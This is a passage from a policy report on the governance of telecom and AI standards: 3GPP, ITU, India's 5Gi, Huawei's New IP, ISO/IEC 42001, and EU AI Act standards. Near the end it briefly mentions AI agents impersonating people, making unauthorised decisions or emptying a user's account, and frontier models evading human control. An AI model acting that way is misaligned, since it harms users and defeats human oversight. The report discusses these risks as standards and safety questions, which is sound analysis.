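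3GPP issued a statement about listed companies on 3 June 2019, and its chairs briefly had to state at meetings that the work complied with American export rules. The engineering association IEEE, which writes Wi-Fi standards, had issued a similar statement a few days earlier. Members of both organisations reacted badly, and both organisations soon dropped or reversed their statements, as Delimatsis and colleagues recount. In June 2020 the US Commerce Department announced that it was making it easier for American companies to participate more fully in standards work.

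The controls were meant to weaken Huawei, but they risked weakening American companies in meetings where Huawei already had the most delegates. Excluding Huawei could also have split the standard, since China is a huge market and Huawei a major supplier. AI safety bodies may face a harder version of this problem. A radio specification is supposed to become public, but a detailed test for dangerous abilities, such as help with making weapons, could be useful to an attacker, so governments would have better reasons to restrict who sees it.

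### Operators try to regain control

European operators had led the design of GSM, but in 3GPP they became one group of members among several. In response, several large operators founded the Next Generation Mobile Networks Alliance (NGMN) in 2006, which publishes joint requirements for manufacturers to meet. The operators use these requirements to try to present a common position before the detailed design begins, as they had done for GSM. Unlike the GSM memorandum, the requirements do not commit the operators to buy anything.

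The O-RAN Alliance, which operators founded in 2018, went further and wrote technical specifications. An operator traditionally buys a whole base station from one manufacturer, and its parts may not work with anyone else's. O-RAN specifies open interfaces between the parts so operators can combine products from several suppliers. It also defines controllers that can run add-on programs, such as ones that steer traffic away from a crowded cell. *Towards AI-Native RAN* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025), written by employees of the operator China Mobile, credits these interfaces with giving operators more detailed data about their own networks.

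Open interfaces have only partly solved the problem. Soldani, Nahi and colleagues (2026), in *6G*, describe Rakuten Mobile, a Japanese operator that built its network largely from software with open interfaces. They acknowledge that products which follow an open standard are not always interchangeable, and that operators still need better access to the data and management systems of other parts of the network. Rakuten also still depends on specialised radio hardware. It had the advantage of building from scratch, whereas most operators would have to fit new parts into existing networks. Soldani and colleagues work for Rakuten, so they have an interest in presenting its approach as a success.

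Operators may have more influence as buyers than as authors, because manufacturers can't sell a 6G network that operators consider too expensive to install. In June 2026 3GPP agreed that 6G must allow operators to divide base stations into separate parts connected by standard open interfaces, and must offer a smooth migration from 5G. 3GPP also aims for 6G to cover the same area from existing 5G sites, which would spare operators the cost of building many new ones. Ngo and colleagues attribute this caution to the equipment that operators are still paying off. Manufacturers may also have preferred gradual change, since it lets them reuse designs, so these decisions do not prove that operators prevailed.

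### How 3GPP is handling AI in 6G

3GPP plans to publish the first 6G specifications in Release 21. It aims to freeze the service requirements in March 2027, the architecture in June 2028 and the detailed protocols in December 2028, with commercial networks expected around 2030. Nearly every part of this work involves AI. In 5G, separate working groups added AI functions one at a time, and 3GPP later had to reconcile their terms and methods.

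3GPP's specifications cover how the network collects data for an AI model, delivers the model to a device, switches it on, monitors its performance and lets the operator intervene. Li and colleagues note that the network can also fall back on a conventional algorithm. The specifications leave the model itself, including its weights and training, to the company that develops it. Some engineers would like to standardise general types of model as well, but many manufacturers fear that this would reveal trade secrets.

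This division is hardest to maintain when two companies' models have to work together. A phone regularly measures the radio channel and reports the result to the base station. An AI model in the phone could compress this report to use less airtime, and a model in the base station could reconstruct it. If different companies trained the two models, the base station's model may not be able to decode what the phone sends. One company says its proposal would cut the size of these reports more than fivefold, but 3GPP has not adopted it. Trials of training methods that involve both sides are under way because standard procedures alone do not yet guarantee that the two models will work together.

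Ngo and colleagues argue that a technique's chances of reaching the final specifications depend heavily on whether engineers can test it across different manufacturers' products. They cite the exclusion of AI models and the choice of processed summaries over raw data for drone detection. They present this as their own reading of a single release cycle and acknowledge that other factors were also at work. Their argument is plausible, but trade secrecy could also explain the exclusion of models, and raw data might have been too much to transmit. A stronger test would compare the techniques that 3GPP adopted with those it rejected to see whether the adopted ones were easier to test.

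3GPP can leave models unspecified partly because poor performance is easy to recognise. If a model predicts the radio channel badly, the connection suffers, and the operator can return to the older method. Poor performance will be harder to recognise in AI agents. 3GPP is studying how operators could use them to interpret a customer's request in ordinary language and arrange the necessary network services. Participants worry that agents may respond differently to the same request and exchange too many messages. An operator could easily count the messages, but it would also have to judge whether the agent had understood what the customer wanted.

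## The Global South in telecom standardization

The manufacturers and chip makers that shape most decisions in 3GPP come from a few countries. Most of the Global South (the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and the Pacific) has no such companies. At ITU, however, each of these countries has one vote, the same as the United States or China.

Those votes matter in elections. In 2022 Doreen Bogdan-Martin of the United States was elected ITU's secretary-general with 139 votes from the 172 states present, while her Russian opponent received 25. She couldn't have won that many without wide support in the Global South. But Klotz (2023), in *Who drives the international standardisation of telecommunication and digitalisation*, argues that day-to-day technical work influences the content of standards more than the secretary-general does. That work takes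 place in ITU's standing technical committees, called study groups, where a vote is of little use without engineers. ITU treats silence as approval for many drafts, so a country with nobody to read them in effect consents to them.

### What ITU pays for

ITU calls this problem the "standardization gap". Its members adopted a resolution on the subject in 2004 and last revised it in 2024. According to ITU's *Bridging the Standardization Gap*, the resulting programme has four parts: helping developing countries take part in writing standards, helping them apply standards at home, training their staff, and raising money for this work. Japan's communications ministry has long funded the programme.

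ITU's most direct help is a fellowship to attend a meeting. It covers either the flight or a daily allowance for food and lodging. The delegate's employer pays the rest, which can include nearly two weeks of food and lodging in Geneva for a study group meeting. Applicants' governments must have met their financial commitments to ITU, and ITU favours applicants who have already submitted written contributions.

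ITU awards fewer than half of the fellowships that delegates request. Between January 2022 and June 2024 it awarded 318 of 763, or 42% (ITU, 2024). In the first four months of 2025 it awarded 71 of 162, or 44% (ITU, 2025).

Training reaches more people, with 288 attending sessions in the first three months of 2025 on subjects such as working methods and how to write a contribution. ITU also machine-translates formal meeting documents into its six official languages, but it normally provides interpreters only for closing plenary sessions. Study groups make most of their decisions in those sessions, but a delegate who needs an interpreter may have missed the discussions that produced the text.

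Before ITU's 2024 standardization assembly, African governments also proposed, through the African Telecommunications Union (2024), that ITU give regions more technical support in putting existing standards into practice. This support may help a country that buys all its network equipment more than a seat on a drafting committee would.

### Who attends, contributes and chairs

Figures on participation are patchy, and attendance at large assemblies can be misleading. Rutkowski (2012), in *WTSA participants*, found that 38 of 54 African countries had registered for that year's standardization assembly, but complained that many registered participants normally had little to do with ITU's standards work.

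African countries have had trouble preparing joint positions. ITWeb Africa's *African Telecommunications Union plays catch up* describes a third and final attempt to agree on proposals a month before the 2016 assembly. In 2024 the union filed its *African Common Proposals for the work of the Assembly* about a month before that year's assembly.

ITU has 26 regional groups, eight of them for Africa, where countries can prepare contributions to the study groups. An analysis of African participation in Study Group 13, which works on future networks, found that creating a regional group had increased African attendance at the main meetings. But few countries regularly attended the regional group's own meetings, and most delegates there came from the host country (ITU, 2018). The analysis suggested reasons including a lack of interest in the subjects, difficulty writing relevant contributions and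 the absence of national strategies for taking part.

The same regional group received 11 written contributions for a two-day meeting in Abidjan in September 2023, according to ITU (2023), and six for a one-day online meeting the following April. ITU (2026) lists five from May 2026. The meetings differed too much to show whether contributions declined, but the numbers are small for a continent of 54 countries. Two of the five contributions in 2026 concerned the group's own organisation. Zambia's covered the requirements for AI-based networks in places with few resources, which a richer country might overlook.

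Officials from the Global South do hold senior posts. Indian and Egyptian officials chair study groups, and a Mexican official chaired one in 2024. A Saudi official chairs the group that advises on ITU's standards work, and its nine vice-chairs include delegates from Senegal, Côte d'Ivoire, Uzbekistan and Brazil, according to ITU's *Final List of Participants* (2026).

Vice-chairs of ITU study groups don't always attend meetings, though. ITU's records for 11 study group meetings between July 2024 and April 2025 list 21 absences by vice-chairs and none by chairs. None of the absent vice-chairs came from Western Europe, North America, China, Japan or South Korea. Vice-chairs from Uzbekistan accounted for five absences, and vice-chairs from Rwanda, Zambia, Ghana, Argentina and India for others. Some absences had ordinary explanations, such as maternity leave, but the pattern suggests that governments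 find it easier to win a post than to pay for someone to do the work. In January 2026 South Africa submitted a paper on developing countries' part in plenary decisions, so the matter was still on ITU's agenda more than 20 years after the first resolution.

3GPP has no regional partner in Africa or Latin America, so a company from either region has to join through a body based elsewhere. Western companies make up the largest share of its members, although Chinese and Indian participation has grown considerably, according to PYMNTS.

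Travel is a further obstacle. *The Role of Geography and Gender in Telecommunications Standards Participation* (Abrigo, Barón and Rosá, 2025) examines attendance at 2,241 meetings of 3GPP's working groups from 1999 to 2018. Because 3GPP rotates its meetings among cities, the paper can compare how often the same kinds of people attended nearby and distant meetings. Distance and national borders sharply reduced attendance, and distance discouraged women more than men with similar experience. Distance affected the leading companies and senior engineers much less. Rotation is meant to share the burden of travel, but it therefore gives an advantage to companies that can send people anywhere.

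Countries can reduce the burden of travel to standards meetings by hosting them. India's meeting of 3GPP's radio groups in Bengaluru in August 2025 drew more than 1,500 delegates from over 50 countries, a record for a working group meeting, according to TelecomTalk's *India Hosts 3GPP RAN Working Group Meetings on 6G Standardisation in Bengaluru*. Indian researchers could attend without an international flight. Few other countries in the Global South have enough engineers at home to benefit as much.

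### India's wide rural cells

Of the countries discussed here, India has gone furthest in turning a need of the rural poor into part of a mobile standard. *Internet of Things* (2018) explains that India's villages are spread over a large area and that people there move around less while using their phones than people in cities do. The cheapest way to serve them is with a few base stations that each cover a wide area, which engineers call a low-mobility large cell. *All about Indias own 5G called 5Gi*, by the Indian government training institute NTIPRIT, describes wide rural coverage as a gap in 3GPP's 5G technology.

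The Telecommunications Standards Development Society, India (TSDSI), is the country's national telecom standards body and one of 3GPP's seven partners. It is an industry-led non-profit that the government recognises, and its members include operators, manufacturers and universities. The members began working on large cells in 2016, and TSDSI took the requirement for them to ITU.

The phone usually limits the range of a large cell, because its transmitter is much less powerful than the base station's. The phone's amplifier also has to leave some power unused to avoid distorting the signal's peaks. The Indian design relied on π/2-BPSK, a simple encoding method that sends one bit at a time and rotates the signal's phase by a quarter-circle between bits. With suitable filtering, this flattens the peaks and lets the amplifier run closer to full power, but sending one bit at a time is slow.

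If this doubles the power a phone can transmit, and signals weaken with the fourth power of distance, the cell's radius grows by about 19% and its area by about 41%. An operator would then need about 29% fewer base stations to cover the same district, which could determine whether it covers the district at all.

TSDSI added these features to 3GPP's 5G and submitted the result to ITU as a separate technology, later known as 5Gi. ITU's radio experts approved it in November 2020, and it entered the same Recommendation as 3GPP's version. TSDSI argued that 5Gi could also help other countries with poor rural coverage, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Vodafone Idea to use 5Gi (ITU M.2150-LMLC) in trials*.

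ITU's approval gave 5Gi official standing, but no phones supported it. The operators Jio and Airtel told the Indian government that 5Gi had no "device ecosystem" and should remain optional, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Jio and Airtel against 5Gi standard*. They warned that making it mandatory would raise smartphone prices. Operators had an interest in avoiding the cost of a national variant, but their warning was plausible. A phone maker that designs and tests a separate model for one country has to recover the cost from customers there, and rural customers were among those least able to pay.

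The two sides settled the matter in December 2021. 3GPP endorsed two changes to its specifications, and TSDSI agreed to use the merged version in India and stop updating 5Gi at ITU, according to 3GPP (2021). TSDSI announced the completed merger in April 2022.

The merger of the 5Gi and 5G standards gave India a better chance of buying equipment suited to its villages at world prices. TSDSI's chairman, N. G. Subramaniam, said that both Indian-made and imported equipment would meet the Indian requirements, according to Communications Today's *Telecom carriers may enhance coverage once 5Gi, 5G standards merge*. But the merger did not require operators to build large rural cells, and operators normally switch on a feature only when they expect it to be profitable.

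How much India changed the standard is less clear. TSDSI (2022) called the new feature "indigenously developed technology", while 3GPP described its two changes as clarifying how π/2-BPSK was specified. Both can be accurate, since a small change to a shared specification can matter more in practice than a complete national standard that nobody implements.

In return, India gave up a separate standard that it could have developed without other countries' consent. Indian companies lost the head start it might have given them at home, and the government lost a possible bargaining tool like China's own 3G standard. India can still propose changes in 3GPP, but it now needs the support of companies with other priorities.

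In the compatibility game described earlier, India gave up its preferred design to avoid a mismatch, but only after getting part of it into the shared standard. Its huge market gave manufacturers a reason to accommodate it, and TSDSI already had a seat in 3GPP and members who could spend six years on the problem. A small African country could have taken the same proposal to ITU, but it would have had much less to offer manufacturers.

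### The New IP proposal

ITU also attracts proposals that would face stronger resistance in industry bodies. In September 2019 Huawei, with support from two Chinese operators and a Chinese research institute, proposed that ITU begin work on "New IP", an extension and redesign of the Internet Protocol. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open body of engineers, maintains that protocol, which sets the rules for sending data across the internet.

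Huawei described New IP as a research initiative for services expected around 2030, such as holographic calls and remote surgery. It would have supported variable-length addresses, guaranteed delivery times and built-in security. *Standardising the splinternet* (Hoffmann, Lazanski and Taylor, 2020) described New IP as part of a long-term Chinese strategy to use bodies such as the ITU to legitimise and protect the country's technologies in the world market. France-IX's *RIPE opposes the "New IP" plan* reported that Iran, Russia and Saudi Arabia supported the plan.

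A government with few strong technology companies would naturally take such a proposal to ITU, where its vote counts. This doesn't fully explain why Huawei chose ITU, since Huawei was already prominent in the industry bodies. But Huawei could not have persuaded the IETF's engineers to replace their own design just by sending many delegates. An ITU standard would also have had the backing of governments, some of which adopt ITU texts as national policy.

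Engineers objected that the new addresses would not work with the existing ones. Translating between the two systems would have made connections slower and less reliable, and the internet might have split into separate parts. The Internet Society, a non-profit that supports the IETF, pointed out that some of the promised performance was physically impossible. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so no protocol can deliver data across the world in that time. IEEE warned ITU against duplicating existing work.

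ETNO, the European operators' association, said nobody had yet established a need for New IP and warned that operators might have to replace equipment before it had paid for itself. In *Do We Need a New IP?*, Hogewoning argued on behalf of RIPE NCC, the registry that allocates internet addresses in Europe and the Middle East, that changes to the internet's protocols should be left to the IETF. These organisations were defending their own investments and the IETF's authority, but incompatible addresses would have been a problem regardless of who raised the issue.

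Huawei renamed the proposal "Future Vertical Communication Networks" in July 2020 without changing its substance. That December, two ITU study groups declined to take it up and agreed to stop discussing it until at least March 2022. Parts of it soon returned under other names, including "polymorphic networking" in March 2021. In June 2021, participants at an ITU workshop for Africa discussed a new group on 6G networking. NANOG's *Proposals at ITU-T for Internet Evolution Raise Serious Concerns; According to ISOC* reports that a related proposal appeared in a draft resolution on internet addresses for developing countries in June 2022.

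There is little evidence that African governments as a group wanted New IP. The African Union and the African Telecommunications Union published a white paper with Huawei in November 2022 (Huawei 2022), but it was about IPv6, the IETF's existing replacement for the internet's older addresses. The paper shows that Huawei had close relations with the continent's main telecom bodies, which could help it win support for later proposals.

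### Facial recognition

The proposals on facial recognition dealt with how governments and employers would use it on people. In 2019 the Financial Times obtained leaked drafts of ITU standards proposed by Chinese companies, including ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom. According to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech companies are shaping UN facial recognition standards*, one draft required systems to store features such as race, skin colour, birthmarks and scars in a database. Suggested uses included police checks in public places, monitoring attendance at work, and comparing a list of fugitives with the local population.

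Human rights lawyers objected that this went beyond technical specification into policy. A standard can make cameras compatible by specifying a common file format, without recommending that police search a whole population. The United States had placed Dahua and seven other Chinese technology companies on its Entity List that year over their role in abuses against Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities, but the listing did not stop them from proposing standards at the ITU.

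The proposals mattered to Africa because governments there, as in the Middle East and Asia, often adopt ITU standards as policy. Biometric Update's *Standards for biometric surveillance being drafted for ITU by Chinese businesses* quotes the view that African states "tend to go along" with Chinese proposals because they lack the resources to develop their own. Chinese companies could also gain data from African countries to help their systems recognise darker-skinned people more accurately.

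Neither article names an African country that adopted the drafts, and a government might buy Chinese cameras because of their price, regardless of what the ITU recommends. The 2022 election also suggests that many developing countries do not vote as a bloc with Russia and China. But a government that votes independently may still lack the staff to examine a technical draft, and it can use its equal vote to reject a harmful standard only if someone notices the harm in time.

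### Benefits without a seat

Countries can also gain a great deal from standards that others wrote. *Comparison of Wireless Standards-Setting* notes that many countries lacked the technical capacity to develop a mobile standard and had to choose among foreign ones. Adopting a foreign standard spared them the cost of failed designs and let them buy equipment that manufacturers were already producing in bulk.

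The evidence on access broadly supports this argument. GSM reached billions of users, and most of their countries had no part in its original design. Gruber and Verboven's results for analogue systems suggest that countries probably did better by adopting one foreign standard than by allowing several. A government could also speed up adoption by licensing more operators, which required no influence over standards.

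A global standard can also save customers money, even in countries that hold no patents and so send royalties abroad without receiving any. Suppose a phone built for a small national market costs $100, while mass production brings the price of a GSM phone down to $50. Even if the GSM maker adds a 13% royalty, the highest estimate given earlier, the customer pays $56.50. Indian operators used the same reasoning when they warned about 5Gi.

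About a third of the world's population was still offline when ITU reported on its work in 2025. Some of these people have no signal, while others can't afford a phone or have little use for the internet, so the figure does not measure the failure of any standard. But it suggests that cheap phones designed for other markets were not enough for everyone. India's large cells addressed one of the remaining obstacles, the lack of signal.

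Cheap equipment also didn't necessarily help countries build their own industries. El Kadi drew on 107 interviews to study Huawei and ZTE in Algeria and Egypt, and found that the companies' contribution to local technological progress was "at best mixed".

Foreign standards best served countries that had no part in setting them when customers there wanted the same things as customers elsewhere, such as low prices and phones that worked abroad. They worked less well for these countries when needs differed or the harm was hard to see. Customers outside Europe could compare GSM phone prices in a shop, but few could have known that their network might be using A5/2, the weak export cipher.

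## The formal standards bodies take up AI, 2017 to 2026

ISO, IEC and ITU give poorer countries a vote and have WTO recognition, unlike any group of AI companies. They also started early, with ISO and IEC publishing a report on the trustworthiness of AI in 2020, two years before ChatGPT. But their AI standards have mostly covered how companies organise their work, and no formal standard had legal effect under the EU's AI Act until October 2026.

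### A standard for managing AI

ISO and IEC write their AI standards in a joint committee called SC 42, where each participating country's national standards body has one vote. *European standardization in flux* (Hennessy and Mügge, 2026) lists 51 participating and 26 observing members, including the United States, China, Russia and Saudi Arabia. By July 2026 the committee had published 44 standards and was developing 48 more, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026).

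Many of these documents define terms or give advice. One sets out the basic vocabulary of AI, another offers guidance on managing risk, and a third describes statistical measures of bias. A technical report from 2021 treats bias as a kind of inaccuracy, and so does not address what would be fair.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a management standard for which companies can earn certification. It requires an organisation to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks and effects of its systems, keep records, audit itself and correct the problems it finds.

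Suppose two companies sell chatbots that sometimes give dangerous medical advice. Both assess the risk, record their decisions and review them every year. One releases its chatbot only when fewer than one answer in 10,000 is dangerous, while the other accepts one in 100. Both could earn the certificate, because the standard sets no limit on dangerous answers.

Auditing the organisation has a practical advantage, though, because developers change their models constantly. A certificate for a company's procedures lasts longer than one for a particular model, which could soon lose its value. This may help explain why ISO/IEC 42001 is one of the few international AI standards that companies have begun to use. Roberts and Ziosi cite Anthropic and the Indian technology company Infosys as examples.

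### How the AI Act hands over the details

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its heaviest requirements on "high-risk" systems, such as certain AI tools for hiring, education, policing and running critical infrastructure. The Act requires these systems to be accurate, robust and open to human oversight, but leaves the details to harmonised standards. In May 2023, before the Act was final, the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, cybersecurity and conformity assessment.

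The two bodies had created a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. It is now their largest technical committee, with more than 1,000 experts. By November 2025 it had published or begun 40 documents, 31 of them intended as harmonised standards.

A working group drafts the text. The draft then goes to a public enquiry, in which national standards bodies and other interested parties can comment. Normally, the national bodies then hold a formal vote. The Commission checks whether the finished standard meets the requirements of the Act and, if it does, cites it in the EU's *Official Journal*. From then on, companies that follow the standard get the presumption of conformity.

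The Commission's request covers only the Act's rules for high-risk systems. The Act has separate rules for developers of general-purpose models, and JTC 21 is not writing standards for those rules. So a company that builds a hiring tool on a frontier developer's model may have a harmonised standard to follow, while the model's developer does not.

JTC 21 could not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001 to meet the Act's requirement that providers have a quality management system. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, the European Commission explained that risk means different things in the international standard and the Act. Hennessy and Mügge describe this as the difference between a company's operational risks and risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A hiring tool that unfairly rejects thousands of applicants might pose little risk to the company that uses it if none of them sues.

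The mismatch also gives the EU a defence under WTO rules, because a standard written for the wrong risks could count as ineffective for achieving the EU's aims. But companies that already hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate will have more work to do in Europe.

### Delay and the rift of October 2025

CEN and CENELEC were due to deliver the standards by April 2025. A Council of the EU presentation records that the Commission later moved the deadline to August 2026. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with how detailed the requirements were and how the standards fitted together.

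The European Trade Union Confederation takes part in JTC 21, and its *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that Commission officials attributed much of the delay to a shortage of technical expertise. The group working on risk management had more than 400 requests to reconsider how it had handled comments. The cybersecurity group was rewriting its draft because the Commission had found that the draft did not meet the conditions for a harmonised standard.

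In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC changed the procedure. They asked JTC 21 to form a small group of experts already active in the committee to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive the drafts for information and final comments, and the public enquiry would follow as usual. If the enquiry's result was positive, the boards would skip the formal vote and leave any remaining comments for the next version of the standard.

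CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) described this as an exceptional and temporary measure that kept the process open. The public enquiry still allowed objections. But a working group that receives a nearly finished text has less influence than one that writes it, and a company or consumer group with a valid comment might have to wait for the second edition.

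ISO and IEC reacted within days. Agreements between the European and international bodies let them develop a standard together and approve it at the same time, so companies don't have to follow two versions. *EU AI standard setters' pause of consensus process has international fallout* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that because the Europeans had suspended their consensus process, SC 42 decided not to develop two standards for the AI Act in parallel with them. The United States was among the countries that opposed European leadership of the work.

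Cooperation continued after the rift. Two months later, SC 42 was still leading work on a standard for logging the activity of AI systems, which JTC 21 planned to use. But the dispute showed that a standards body that speeds up its procedure can lose the agreement of another. The GSM committee had also struggled to meet a deadline, and did so by postponing features such as text messages. JTC 21 instead shortened the stages at which members could disagree, which other standards bodies found harder to accept.

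### One standard in force, and later deadlines

JTC 21's first harmonised standard, EN 18286, covers the quality management systems of companies that provide high-risk AI. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and that it gained legal effect on 14 October.

EN 18286 gives companies a recognised way to document and control their work, but it relies on the other standards to specify how accurate or secure a system must be. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) therefore exaggerates when it declares that "this standard changes everything."

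Those standards are further behind. CEN-CENELEC's drafts on risk management (*AI Risk Management*, 2026) and cybersecurity (*prEN 18282*) both went out for public enquiry in May 2026. The forecast publication date for *prEN 18282* is 12 January 2027. The Commission still has to assess each standard after publication.

The EU has postponed the rules that the standards are meant to support. An amending law that took effect on 27 July moved the starting date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in areas such as hiring and policing. For AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, it moved the date to 2 August 2028, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists the late standards as one reason for the change. If the cybersecurity standard appears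 on time, companies facing the December 2027 date will have less than 11 months to apply it.

According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the Commission had first proposed the new dates as the latest start dates, and the rules could have applied earlier if the standards and other guidance were ready. Under that plan, a company that disliked the rules would have had a reason to slow the drafting. With fixed dates, it gains nothing from delay unless it expects another postponement, and it may lose the easiest way to prove compliance. The Commission blamed the delays on missing expertise, not on obstruction, but the first postponement may lead some companies to expect a second.

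### How the Commission keeps control

The Commission gains technical knowledge by delegating the details, but it gives up some control over partly political questions, such as how much bias a hiring tool may show. Hennessy and Mügge call this the "delegation dilemma". They examined more than 50 documents, interviewed ten people off the record, and identified eleven tactics in six categories. The table gives an example of each category.

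| Means of control | Example |
|---|---|
| Legal authority | A 2022 law reserves decisions on standards the Commission requests to national standards bodies |
| Persuasion | The EU promoted the term "trustworthy AI", which standards bodies then took up |
| Negotiation | Officials discuss the content of a request with CEN and CENELEC before issuing it |
| Money | The EU and its EFTA partners pay part of the European bodies' costs |
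| Convening and endorsement | The Commission decides which standards to cite in the *Official Journal* |
| Withdrawal of support | The AI request gave ETSI a secondary role after the Commission criticised the voting power of multinationals there |

These methods give the Commission much more influence over European bodies than over ISO and IEC. CEN and CENELEC can write harmonised standards only because EU law allows them to. ISO and IEC would lose some prestige if the EU stopped recognising them, but could continue their work.

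The Commission has supervised the AI standards unusually closely. Seven of its officials are registered as observers in JTC 21. The Commission says they explain the law and comment on drafts but do not vote or write the text. It is also using its own staff to assess the finished standards, a job it usually gives to outside consultants. If a standard is inadequate, the Commission can write its own "common specifications" instead.

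Hennessy and Mügge suggest that if the Commission pressed for the October 2025 change, it came close to taking over the authority of CEN and CENELEC. The Commission has confirmed that it urged the two bodies to deal with the delays, and it later supported their solution. This is evidence that the Commission pressed them to work faster, but not that it chose the method. They also had their own reasons to act, since they had already missed a deadline.

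Despite close supervision, it remains unclear whom the drafters represent. In 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated JTC 21 and that the public could not find out whom the experts worked for. The Commission replied that it had no records of their employers, and cited a survey by the committee in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the participants.

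That share is weak evidence of balance because it counts people, not the hours they work, and because "independent" experts may include consultants with industry clients. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees contrasted experts whom large technology companies pay to spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil society experts who struggle to find five.

Still, people outside industry have a stronger position in JTC 21 than they had in 3GPP's work on wiretapping, where no consumer or privacy group attended the New Orleans meeting. The EU funds consumer, trade union, environmental and small business organisations to take part in standards work, and the small business organisation leads the working group on risk and quality management. The European Ombudsman (2026) closed the inquiry on 25 November without finding maladministration by the Commission, but the decision did not establish that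 the committee was balanced.

### ITU's work on AI

ITU has published many AI standards, but most are about using AI in telecom networks. Roberts and Ziosi found that the standards mention fairness only in passing, in documents for particular sectors such as health. ITU has recently taken up broader questions, though mainly through declarations and preparatory work.

On 2 December 2025, ITU, ISO and IEC issued the Seoul Statement at a summit in South Korea with more than 300 expected participants from 65 countries. According to ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025), they promised to consider the social effects of AI when writing standards, deepen their understanding of how standards affect human rights, involve a wider range of people, and help build skills. These commitments could improve later standards, but none requires a developer to test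 a model or meet a safety limit.

ITU's most relevant project for advanced AI is a focus group on keeping AI agents, systems that act on a person's behalf, identifiable, accountable and under human control. It was launched on 9 July 2026. *UN's digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy* (Constantin, 2026) explains that agents can impersonate people or make decisions that nobody authorised. A focus group gathers experts and ideas before formal standards work begins, so its conclusions will not bind anyone.

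ITU is well suited to part of this problem. An agent's identifier is useful only if many companies' systems recognise it, just as a telephone number works only if other networks can route calls to it. Companies that want their agents to make purchases or bookings would have a reason to adopt a common format. But an identifier would not stop an agent from emptying its user's bank account. Keeping an agent within its user's instructions is a safety problem, and a developer may not gain enough from solving it to pay for the tests.

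ITU's governments set its priorities for the next four years at a conference in Doha that ended on 27 November 2026. Of the 194 member states, 179 attended and 158 signed the Final Acts, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*. *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the governments agreed to promote the secure and interoperable use of AI, support AI standards that make communications technology more efficient and resilient, and help developing countries build AI skills.

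These aims follow from ITU's experience with networks. They could help an operator that uses AI to predict equipment failures or a government with few AI specialists. But they give ITU no clear role in testing whether a frontier model could help someone make a weapon or would evade human control. Although ITU has the widest membership of governments, it has little work under way on the risks that frontier developers are most likely to create.

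### China between committees and open models

Researchers disagree about how much influence China has in the formal bodies. Hennessy and Mügge cite work on China's growing representation in ISO and IEC, as well as studies that found greater European and North American influence over digital standards. China has one vote in SC 42, like every other participating country, but it can also send many engineers and propose new projects.

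In 2003 China planned to require every wireless device sold in the country to support WAPI, its own Wi-Fi security standard. The United States and others objected that this was a trade barrier, and China gave up the general requirement, though some government departments still have to use WAPI. Zhu, Sinkkonen and Mattlin, in *Strategic technology competition revisited* (2025), argue that the episode shows that China knows well how to use access to its market as a bargaining tool. As with India's 5Gi, the size of the country's market gave it influence over foreign companies but did not make a separate standard attractive to them.

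Zhu and colleagues find that the Chinese government has moved from a state-led to a company-led strategy for AI standards. American export controls and growing suspicion of Chinese proposals have made it harder for China to win support in international committees. The government has responded by encouraging open-source AI and directing more of its standards diplomacy at the Global South. Developers abroad can download an open Chinese model and build products on it without waiting for a committee to agree on a standard.

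Wide use of open Chinese models could make Chinese formats and software tools common in practice, much as GSM spread through sales without a global vote. It is a less reliable way to spread safety rules, because someone who downloads an open model can change it or remove its safeguards. Chinese law also requires AI products to respect "socialist core values", and a foreign company that uses a Chinese model may inherit some of the resulting restrictions. But using the model does not commit that company to any Chinese test or reporting duty.

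China also has a channel to the European committee. In July 2026 the chair of JTC 21, Sebastian Hallensleben, attended a conference in Shanghai, where the two sides discussed possible cooperation on AI governance and testing, according to CEN-CENELEC (2026). They announced no joint standard. Their legal requirements differ considerably, so they may find it easier to agree on how to measure a system's performance than on what it should be allowed to do.

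### What 50 experts said about the formal route

Roberts and Ziosi studied how well formal bodies can handle advanced AI by interviewing 50 experts from standards bodies, competing organisations, governments and companies. They chose this mix partly because people who write standards have an interest in defending their own institution. The study focused on unfair bias in language models and did not examine tests for dangers such as weapons development.

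The interviewees respected the formal bodies' procedures but said few companies had adopted their AI standards, partly because companies felt overwhelmed by the number of alternatives. Industry consortia and AI safety institutes publish guidance on many of the same subjects, and frontier developers cover them in their own safety frameworks. Some interviewees thought regulation or certification could increase adoption, but they worried that frequent changes to models would undermine certificates.

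The bodies are also slow. An ISO standard takes 18, 24 or 36 months to develop. A company that released a major model every six months would release three to six in that time. In late 2025, three years after ChatGPT appeared, SC 42 was still completing amendments to cover generative AI in its basic vocabulary and its framework for machine learning.

Wider participation can make the process slower still. One interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the work. New members also sometimes reopened questions on which the committee had nearly agreed, which took time. They may have had good reasons, especially if the earlier discussion had overlooked the people they represented.

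Some large technology companies had considerable influence because they placed experts in several national committees, each of which could cast a vote in ISO or IEC. 3GPP had a similar problem with subsidiaries and capped the votes of each corporate group. A cap would be harder to apply in ISO, where the votes formally belong to countries and a company's influence depends on persuading each national committee.

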